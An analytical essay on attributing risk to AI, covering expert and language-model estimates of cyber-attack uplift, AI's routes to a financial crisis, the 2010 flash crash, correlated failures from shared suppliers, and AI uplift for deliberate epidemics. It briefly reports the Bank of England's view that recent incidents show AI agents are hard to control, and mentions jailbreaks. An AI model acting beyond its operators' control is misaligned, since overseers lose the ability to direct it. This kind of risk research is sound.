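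Experts then estimate uplift. The researchers ask them to imagine that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete a step such as the first break-in. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave 50 estimates for the small-business ransomware scenario (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), discussed them with the others, then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the researchers did it for only one scenario. They also skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Skipping one such step seems reasonable, but if three steps each succeed 90% of the time now and AI made all three certain, the overall success rate could rise by more than a third.

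In the last step, a computer draws a value for each factor from a randomly chosen expert's range and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly losses. The underlying structure is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as a case study.

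### What the nine models found

With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both tests. The researchers had excluded attacks where they did not expect AI to help, which makes the result of seven out of nine less impressive.

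They express uplift as a multiple of the baseline, dividing the average loss with AI by the average loss without it. Small-business ransomware shows how the multiples arise. The most likely number of criminal groups rises from 10 to 12 with late-2025 AI and to 18 with the hypothetical system, and attempts per group rise from 200 to 215 and then 250. Multiplying these gives about 1.3 times as many attacks as before, and then 2.2 times. The most likely yearly loss is $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million with the hypothetical system. (Neither is comparable with the $102 million baseline, which is a simple product of best guesses and not the peak of a simulated distribution.)

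The uncertainty is much larger than the increase. For late-2025 AI, the 5th percentile is $9 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much.

None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. To compare them, the researchers calculated Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, so each factor's contribution depends only on its own increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the success rate by half, losses would triple, and the increase in attackers would account for 63% of the uplift. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. One reason given was that criminals who attack more often are more likely to attract police attention.

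Even within one scenario, the bottleneck for attackers can change as AI improves. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports human experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. In these estimates, attackers without AI have more trouble gaining administrator privileges on a machine than spreading to other machines, but the reverse is true with late-2025 AI. A defence designed around the earlier bottleneck may therefore target the wrong step.

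Late-2025 AI is already out of date. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every step of an attack on a simulated network, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both models then exceeded the faster trend. The study's hypothetical system is probably now a better guide than its "state of the art".

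### Can language models replace the experts?

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five invented security experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

We can compare the language model's estimates with a human panel's only for small-business ransomware. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

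This also weakens the finding that no factor dominates. Three of the four factors are quantities, for which the language model gave much lower figures than people did. The fourth is a probability, for which the model's figures agreed with people's. If a human panel had estimated all nine scenarios, it might well have attributed more of the uplift to the number of attackers or the damage they do.

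Some of the language model's estimates were also inconsistent, because they fell as the tasks became harder. By assumption, an AI system that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, so it should help attackers at least as much as a system that can solve only the easier ones.

AI seemed to reduce the risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but these reductions may partly be artefacts. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers, which is possible. However, its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but one time in ten costs $11 million, so the average is $2 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare expensive case will halve the average, even without believing that AI has changed anything.

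*Scalable Delphi* (2026) concludes more optimistically that language models can replace panels of experts in structured risk assessment, with judgements that agree with people's and take minutes instead of months. But that agreement is only useful if the people are right, and the human panel had lapses too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Nobody has yet checked the nine models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and I would extend that advice to the ranking of the factors.

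The models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI and that defenders change nothing, so even with better estimates they would not measure the marginal risk of releasing an AI system that defenders can also use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders as well. The BIS considers it an open question whether the newest AI models will help or harm cyber resilience overall.

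A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would be better to describe an AI system to experts and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Experts could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as new attackers rushing in when an attack proves profitable, or heavier spending on defence as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. It agreed that the biggest drawback of its models for now was probably that they are static, since a single figure for attacks per attacker does not capture well how things might change after a first attack. The commenter may well be right about how to estimate the size of the risk, but dividing that risk between AI and other causes requires some breakdown. A direct estimate could at least serve as a check on that breakdown.

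### A procedure

The following procedure combines the threat model with the fault tree. The example is an imaginary group of hospitals, and all its numbers are invented.

1. Name the disaster and the vulnerability. The disaster is that every hospital loses its patient records for a week. The vulnerability is that the backups fail half the time when staff need them. (One survey quoted in the cyber study put the failure rate at 58%.)
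2. List all the triggers, including those without an attacker. Each year there is a chance of a serious break-in, a 3% chance of a faulty software update and a 1% chance of a fire or flood.
3. State AI's part in each. AI helps criminals break in and helps the hospitals' staff to repair flaws. It has no effect on the other two triggers.
4. Fix the baseline. Here it is the same hospitals, with the tools that criminals and staff had before the AI system came out. The chance of a break-in was then 6%.
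5. Estimate the risk with and without AI. AI-assisted criminals would raise the chance of a break-in to 9%, but AI-assisted repairs bring it down to 8%. If the triggers are independent, the risk of disaster is 5.8% with AI and 4.9% without it, and AI's attributable fraction is about 16%.
6. Test each defence against all the triggers.

| Defence | Effect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.8% |
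| Filter that stops the extra AI-assisted break-ins | Break-ins fall from 8% to 6% | 4.9% |
| Installing updates at one hospital first | Faulty updates fall from 3% to 1% | 4.9% |
| Offline backups that staff test regularly | Backup failures fall from 50% to 20% | 2.3% |

The filter removes all the risk that AI adds, but more than four fifths of the total risk remains. The backups work against all three triggers, which makes them an all-hazards defence, but only for the disaster named in the first step. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly just steals it. Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen records, so that disaster needs a separate tree.

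### When AI is more than a trigger

The procedure assumes that the vulnerability exists independently of the triggers. This assumption fails when an AI system searches for weaknesses. CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites an Anthropic report that companies using Mythos found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Suppose a company has 20 systems, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. An attacker who tries one at random has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, but one who can check all 20 has a 64% chance, even though the company's systems are no weaker than before.

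Searching also lets attackers strike when a system is fragile. In the payment network, the AI trigger had a 2% chance every year, whether or not the network was fragile. If attackers use AI to check first and strike only when the network is fragile, the same average rate means a 4% chance in fragile years and none in the others. The risk of disaster rises from 4.92% to 5.84%, and AI's attributable fraction from 18.7% to 31.5%. Counting attacks would not reveal either increase, because the average number of attacks stays the same.

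The owner can run the same search and repair what it finds. If this reduced the share of years in which the network is fragile from 50% to about 34%, the risk would return to 4%, and AI would have made no difference overall. So for this kind of AI system, the analyst has to estimate how quickly each side finds flaws and how quickly the owner repairs them, as well as how often attackers strike.

Gradual harm is even harder to attribute to AI. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts the accumulative risk described earlier, in which small disruptions wear down resilience, with decisive risk, an abrupt event in which a superintelligent AI system causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Decisive risk is easier to attribute because that particular disaster could not happen without the AI system. AI's attributable fraction is therefore 100%, and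 the only difficulty is estimating the probability. Murray and colleagues accordingly say that scenarios involving loss of control over AI have no baseline in the usual sense.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and unemployment have weakened trust and the economy. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments cannot cooperate well enough to recover. A fault tree drawn on the day of the attack would have the weakened society as a starting condition and include only AI's part in the attack.

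The payment network shows how much this could miss. Suppose AI never triggers a disaster, but dependence on it increases the share of time the network is fragile by 2 percentage points each year. After ten years, the network is fragile 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the yearly chance of a non-AI trigger is still 8%, the yearly risk of disaster is 5.6% instead of 4%, so AI accounts for 29% of the risk.

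Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring for early warning signs and simulating how the harms interact, but acknowledges that such models still need development and testing. The SaferAI method does not fill this gap, because Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. An analyst could repeat the procedure every year, estimating both the current vulnerability and what it would have been without AI. The estimate without AI will become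 more speculative as AI spreads, because there will be fewer hospitals, banks and power companies without AI to compare with.

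## Would AI cause a financial crisis or set off one already in the making?

AI features prominently in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, both published in November 2026. It could contribute to a crisis in four ways, playing a different role in each.

| Route | AI's main part | What would spread the damage |
|---|---|---|
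| Fall in the value of AI companies | Trigger | Investors' borrowing, withdrawals from funds, high public debt |
| Debt taken on to build AI | Vulnerability | Links between AI companies and their lenders |
| AI systems that trade or lend alike | Amplifier | Borrowing, and markets with few buyers |
| AI-assisted cyber attacks | More frequent triggers, and amplifier | Dependence on the same few suppliers |

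The first two routes concern AI as an industry. They would be dangerous even if no AI system ever made a mistake, and another fashionable industry could have created them, as internet companies did in the 1990s. Only the last two routes depend on what AI systems do.

### A fall in AI share prices

The ECB thinks current share prices depend on very ambitious expectations of what AI companies will earn. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank's warning that "a shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing". According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB named worries about financing and competition from cheaper AI models as two things that could upset these expectations. Cheaper models would be a success for the technology and would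 benefit customers, but companies that had borrowed to build expensive models would lose.

The first shock could come from outside AI. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), point out in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that higher yields on government bonds could depress the value of AI-related assets. A yield is the return an investor gets from a bond at its current price, and when safe bonds pay more, profits expected far in the future are worth less by comparison. Yields have been rising because of higher energy prices, worries about public finances and, in some countries, strong growth. If rising yields brought AI shares down, the energy shock would be one of the triggers and the high share prices would be a vulnerability. But people might well see AI shares fall first, and they would then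 blame AI.

It is also hard to say what would have happened without AI. The ECB believes that optimism about AI has supported investment and growth and partly offset the energy shock. Without the boom, the euro area would be less exposed to a fall in AI shares, but its economy would probably be weaker.

In November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England concluded that some hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by cutting their borrowing, but that little of the stress had spread to other markets. So a very large loss on shares need not cause a crisis, as the collapse of internet shares had already shown. But this was a mild test, because a longer fall would give lenders time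 to call in loans and investors time to withdraw their money.

### The older weaknesses

Three weaknesses that do not depend on AI could turn such a fall into something worse.

The first is leverage. The Bank of England says that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries. A fund that loses money on AI shares may have to repay some of its loans, and government bonds are often the easiest assets to sell. Something like this bond selling has already happened in France, where market intelligence suggests that hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push up government bond yields. British government bonds were hardly affected.

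Many investment funds let investors withdraw at short notice but hold assets that take longer to sell at a fair price. Investors who leave early get a better price, so everyone has a reason to withdraw quickly. The ECB warns that growing leverage and pressure from withdrawals could expose this weakness.

Public debt is rising relative to national income around the world, which the Bank of England says leaves governments less able to respond to future shocks. Government bond yields in several rich countries are close to their highest in two decades.

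AI may be making this last weakness slightly worse. The Bank of England suggests that demand for capital to build AI may be raising real interest rates worldwide. But the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), wrote in a letter to two members of the European Parliament that technology companies' bond sales in euros had not significantly affected government bond yields so far. Both statements can be true, because the letter concerns only one currency and one kind of borrowing. Lagarde added that such borrowing was still at an early stage, and that the best protection against spillovers was sound public finances. Sound finances are an all-hazards defence, because they also give a government room to borrow after an energy shock or a pandemic.

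Bank capital is another. The ECB does not consider banks heavily exposed to a fall in AI-related assets, though they could suffer through their links with funds and other non-banks. It describes their capital and liquidity as ample, and attributes their resilience partly to reforms made after the 2007–2009 crisis. Vamvakidis and Wu likewise write that underlying vulnerabilities could determine how much damage a shock does. They want governments to strengthen cyber defences, contain leverage and make public debt more sustainable, and the last two would be good advice even without AI.

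### Debt taken on to build AI

The AI industry is helping to create the vulnerability by borrowing. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but expected companies to fund more of their building with debt and less with their own cash. They also expected private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other non-banks, to play a growing part. By October, Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, was describing a rising share of long-term debt and complex arrangements that do not appear on companies' balance sheets. The Bank for International Settlements published both papers.

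The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together, hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators are borrowing more than the British government.

The larger sums are less visible. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they arise. A technology company signs a long lease on a data centre, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the technology company does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre comes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a joint venture in which the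 investment firm Blue Owl Capital took an 80% stake, so the full debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

The ECB puts such commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The Bank of England's figure for hyperscalers also exceeds $4 trillion, but it includes their ordinary debts. These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some obligations more than once.

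Lichtenberg compares the ECB's concerns with the events of 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the debt would appear on the companies' balance sheets more gradually this time, and their credit ratings would suffer. Lenders cannot pull out of long-term debt as quickly as they stopped renewing the short-term loans of 2007, which makes a sudden run less likely. But if investment funds hold that debt, their own investors may still be able to withdraw quickly. The ECB also worries that some loans will outlast the equipment they paid for.

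Circular financing can also amplify losses. A chipmaker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, so the chipmaker's reported sales depend partly on its own investment. Vamvakidis and Wu report a review of 14 such deals since 2023, in which companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses expected sales and part of its investment at the same time, and the debt in the deal becomes less secure.

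AI's contribution therefore includes part of the debt as well as any fall in share prices. The size of that part depends on what investors would have done with the money without AI, which balance sheets cannot show. AI has added nearly all of the weakness from this debt if they would have left the money in safe assets, but much less if they would have financed some other boom, as they financed American mortgages before 2007.

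### AI systems that trade or lend alike

Suppose every bank in a city uses the same AI model to judge loans. After a bad month for restaurants, the model recommends lending them less. If one bank refuses a restaurant, the others do too, so more restaurants close, and the closures make the recommendation look correct. One cautious bank would have done little harm. Something similar happens in a market when many AI systems sell the same asset at the same moment. In the restaurant example, AI would amplify a downturn that something else started.

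Firms already behaved alike before AI, as the hedge funds in government bonds show, so AI's effect should be measured against that existing similarity. AI would add to the problem if firms that used to disagree came to rely on the same models or data. The Bank of England says that advanced AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether alone or in groups.

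The best-studied example of automated trading systems that amplified a shock is much older, and its explanation has changed over time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier.

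The two US market regulators published their staff's report that September. Its account begins at 2:32 pm, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts on an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

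The report also describes an earlier sale in which the same company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. A large sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash. On 6 May the company sold the same number in about 20 minutes, in a market already nervous about Greek government debt. Offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion before the sale began.

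The economists Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied the high-frequency traders more closely in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They found that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. An earlier version of the study concluded that the traders had not triggered the crash, but had made prices more volatile by how they responded to the heavy selling.

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

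Sarao's guilty plea established what he had done, but not what effect it had. By the authorities' own account, he switched off his program about five minutes before the market reached its low. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the order records and concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. In the paper's simulation, a large sale in that day's conditions could produce a crash without any spoofing.

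Each account suggests a different remedy, such as better selling programs, rules for high-frequency traders or prosecution of spoofers. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped the fall in E-Minis by pausing trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Regulators did not need to know what the trigger was to approve similar pauses for individual shares, which they did in June 2010, three months before the official report and almost five years before the charges against Sarao.

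None of the programs was AI in today's sense, so the episode is only a rough guide. An AI system instructed to sell at a good price might have detected the damage and slowed down, but a hundred such systems might also have detected it at the same time and stopped buying.

### Cyber attacks on shared systems

AI could also help someone attack the financial system from outside. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about the scale that AI gives to attacks on common technologies. AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, more often and in more places. The damage then spreads between institutions through their shared infrastructure, perhaps before people can respond. On this analysis, AI makes triggers more frequent and amplifies them, but the underlying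 vulnerability is that so many firms depend on the same suppliers. Adrian and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen defence.

The ECB thinks AI may help attackers more than banks. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports its argument that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive, and that even well-defended banks are at risk if they lack access to the most advanced models. The Bank of England is concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download. They may be cheaper to run than the models companies keep to themselves, and attackers can more easily remove their safeguards. EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reports that Lagarde's biggest immediate concern for global finance is cyber threats amplified by AI. These concerns are not estimates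 of how likely a crisis is.

A cyberattack on one bank usually harms only that bank. An attack on a payment system or a cloud provider could be more serious, because banks with plenty of money might be unable to pay one another. Customers who cannot see their balances don't know whether their money is gone or the bank's computers are just down, and some will withdraw what they can when service returns. From then on, the crisis would resemble an ordinary bank run, and AI would play no further part in it.

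The IMF note recommends four kinds of measure:

- Governance and technical controls that limit the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do and how far it can spread.
- Better capacity to respond and recover, both at individual institutions and in the systems they share.
- International coordination, since attacks and their effects cross borders.
- Joint action by government, industry and others, because private firms have too little incentive to manage cyber risk adequately. A bank bears the whole cost of its own security, while other banks share the benefit.

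The first two would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They are meant to limit the spread of damage, which is sensible if AI mainly changes speed and scale.

### Ten firms and one flaw

Shared suppliers matter because they make failures happen together. If ten firms each have a 5% chance of failing in any year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is about 0.006%, or once in roughly 16,000 years. If all the risk instead comes from one flaw in software they share, which brings down either all ten or none, that chance is 5%, about 800 times as high. Each firm's risk is still 5%, and failures still average one every two years.

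Even a small shared risk can make simultaneous failures much more likely. If a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of bringing down all ten firms, and independent problems make up the rest of each firm's 5% risk, the chance of at least five failures is about 0.5%. That is roughly 80 times the chance if all the risks were independent, although the shared flaw accounts for only a tenth of each firm's risk.

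Suppose next that all ten firms adopt an AI system that detects fraud and errors. It cuts each firm's independent risk from 5% to 2%, but has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes them all fail.

| Situation | Risk for each firm | Average failures a year | Chance that at least five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | 0.5 | 0.006% |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
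| All of the risk is shared | 5% | 0.5 | 5% |
| All firms adopt the AI system | 3% | 0.3 | 1% |

Each of the ten firms can correctly report that AI has made it safer, because AI has lowered its chance of failure by 2 percentage points. But AI has also raised the chance that at least five of them will fail by about 1 percentage point, to nearly 160 times what it was. AI's attributable fraction is over 99% for that disaster and negative for the failure of any single firm. A regulator who averaged the ten firms' accurate assessments would conclude that the AI system reduced risk.

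This matters if five failures at once are much worse than five in separate years. In banking they usually are, because healthy banks can take over the customers of one failed bank but not those of half the industry.

The risk that AI adds also depends on the baseline, and real firms already share cloud providers, payment systems and operating software. If the ten firms had started with a 1% yearly chance that their common cloud provider would cause them all to fail, the AI system would have roughly doubled the chance of at least five failures instead of multiplying it by 160. If it had replaced an older shared system with the same chance of a fault, it would have added almost no risk. Calculating the marginal risk requires knowing which firms share which suppliers, and a single firm seldom knows what its competitors use.

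Using more suppliers does not always reduce the risk. If five of the firms bought their AI system from one company and five from another, each with its own 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least five failures would rise to about 2%, because either fault would be enough. The chance of all ten failing at once would fall to about 0.01%. With three suppliers serving four, three and three firms, no single fault could cause five failures, and the chance of at least five would drop to about 0.16%. That is still about 25 times as high as before the firms adopted AI, even though each firm is safer.

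## How much does AI add to the risk of a deliberate epidemic?

Most epidemics start naturally. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each killed more than 100,000 people by the usual estimates. That is about one every 27 years, or a yearly chance of nearly 4%. People have also released diseases by accident and on purpose. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Neither release became an epidemic, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person.

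Deliberate attacks with a contagious disease are so rare that experts have almost no record to learn from and must reason about attacks that have not happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with cyber security, where experts can check their judgement against decades of recorded incidents. Alarm about such attacks also predates today's AI. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%.

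Not all companies that make DNA to order check what they are making or for whom, and an attacker might exploit this weakness, which is more than twenty years old. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the danger became clear in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. Private developers produced screening software in the mid-2000s, but DNA companies did not have to use it.

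### What experts predicted

The largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

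On these figures, AI's attributable fraction is 80%. This may understate AI's share, because the 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 that already allows for some chance of better AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 10% chance of reaching the virologists' level and that the risk would then be 1.5%. An overall forecast of 0.3% implies a risk of about 0.17% if AI falls short, so AI's share of the higher risk becomes 89%. The 80% may also overstate the contribution of AI's help with virology, because a forecaster who learns that AI has passed the test may expect faster progress in other kinds of AI too.

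AI's share of the risk also depends on which epidemics are counted. A human-caused epidemic could start with a laboratory accident. If accidents made up 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% and AI did not affect them, AI would raise the risk of a deliberate epidemic from 0.2% to 1.4%, and its share of that risk would be 86%. If all epidemics of this size were counted, including natural ones at 4% a year, AI's share would be about a fifth.

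Most of the experts expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast that this would raise the risk to 1.5%. When the institute surveyed a different group later that year, however, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the second group was less worried from the start, or perhaps a test score seems more alarming as a hypothetical than it does once a model has achieved it and no epidemic has followed. Either way, the 1.5% seems to reflect what experts thought the test meant more than o3's actual effect on the risk.

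Another scenario assumes that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, lower than the 1.5% for a high score on the troubleshooting test. This is odd, because enabling so many people to make a virus sounds worse than a high test score, but a difference of 0.25 percentage points is probably too small to interpret.

The experts then forecast the risk with two kinds of protection in place. AI companies would keep their most capable models private and guard them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Major economies would also require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The median forecast fell to 0.4%. So AI accounts for about three quarters of the 1.25%, but one of the two protections is a rule for DNA companies.

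The 0.4% figure is for both protections together, so we can't tell how much each would achieve alone. AI would add more than the 0.1 points left after subtracting the 0.3% baseline, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower that baseline. If screening lowered it to 0.2%, AI would add 0.2 points, half of the remaining risk.

The reasons behind such forecasts can be hard to examine. An earlier tournament with 169 participants, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, asked for forecasts of catastrophic biological risks without written explanations, because the organisers feared the explanations might be dangerous.

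### Righetti's model

Righetti's model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out governments, and diseases such as anthrax. It has six stages:

1. The number of people in each of three groups. There are about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.
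2. The share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory. Righetti's estimates are 20%, 1% and 0.1%. In the AI scenario they rise to 40%, 11% and 1%.
3. Whether the authorities or other defences would stop them. This is the same with and without AI.
4. The share who would try in a given year. This is about 0.3 per million for the biologists, and 0.03 and 0.01 per million for the other two groups. AI doubles the last two figures.
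5. The chance that an attack takes off and becomes an epidemic, which is about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%.
6. The number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

The AI scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory. The results below come from a simulation, so multiplying the rounded inputs does not reproduce them exactly. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the simulated outcomes, except for the reviewers, where they are the reviewers' own 90% ranges.

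| Result | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

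The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave lower estimates than Righetti. Their estimates still imply that AI accounts for a similar share of the chance of an epidemic, about 83% compared with Righetti's 85%. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year (3,000 to 984,000).

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are less likely to try.

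The overlap between the ranges for the two scenarios doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because the last two stages are the same in both. An error in the estimate for either stage would change both risks by the same factor and leave AI's share at 85%, as with fragility in the payment network.

AI's share depends on the second and fourth stages. The scenario assumes the 10-point increase in the second stage, but an experiment could test it. The fourth is harder to test, because a laboratory trial can measure ability but can't show how many people would want to start an epidemic. On the rounded inputs, about half of the added risk disappears if AI makes people more able to attack but no more likely to try.

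### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the second stage directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier evidence mostly concerned planning on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND study with 45 participants. The attack plans of groups with a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than those of groups with the internet alone. The paper's broader point was that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

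In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, each person worked alone on tasks that simulated the steps of making a virus but did not involve a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that usually block dangerous answers.

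Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. On these figures AI's attributable fraction would be slightly negative, but nine successes are too few to conclude much from this comparison alone. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

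Other results point to a modest benefit. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.6.

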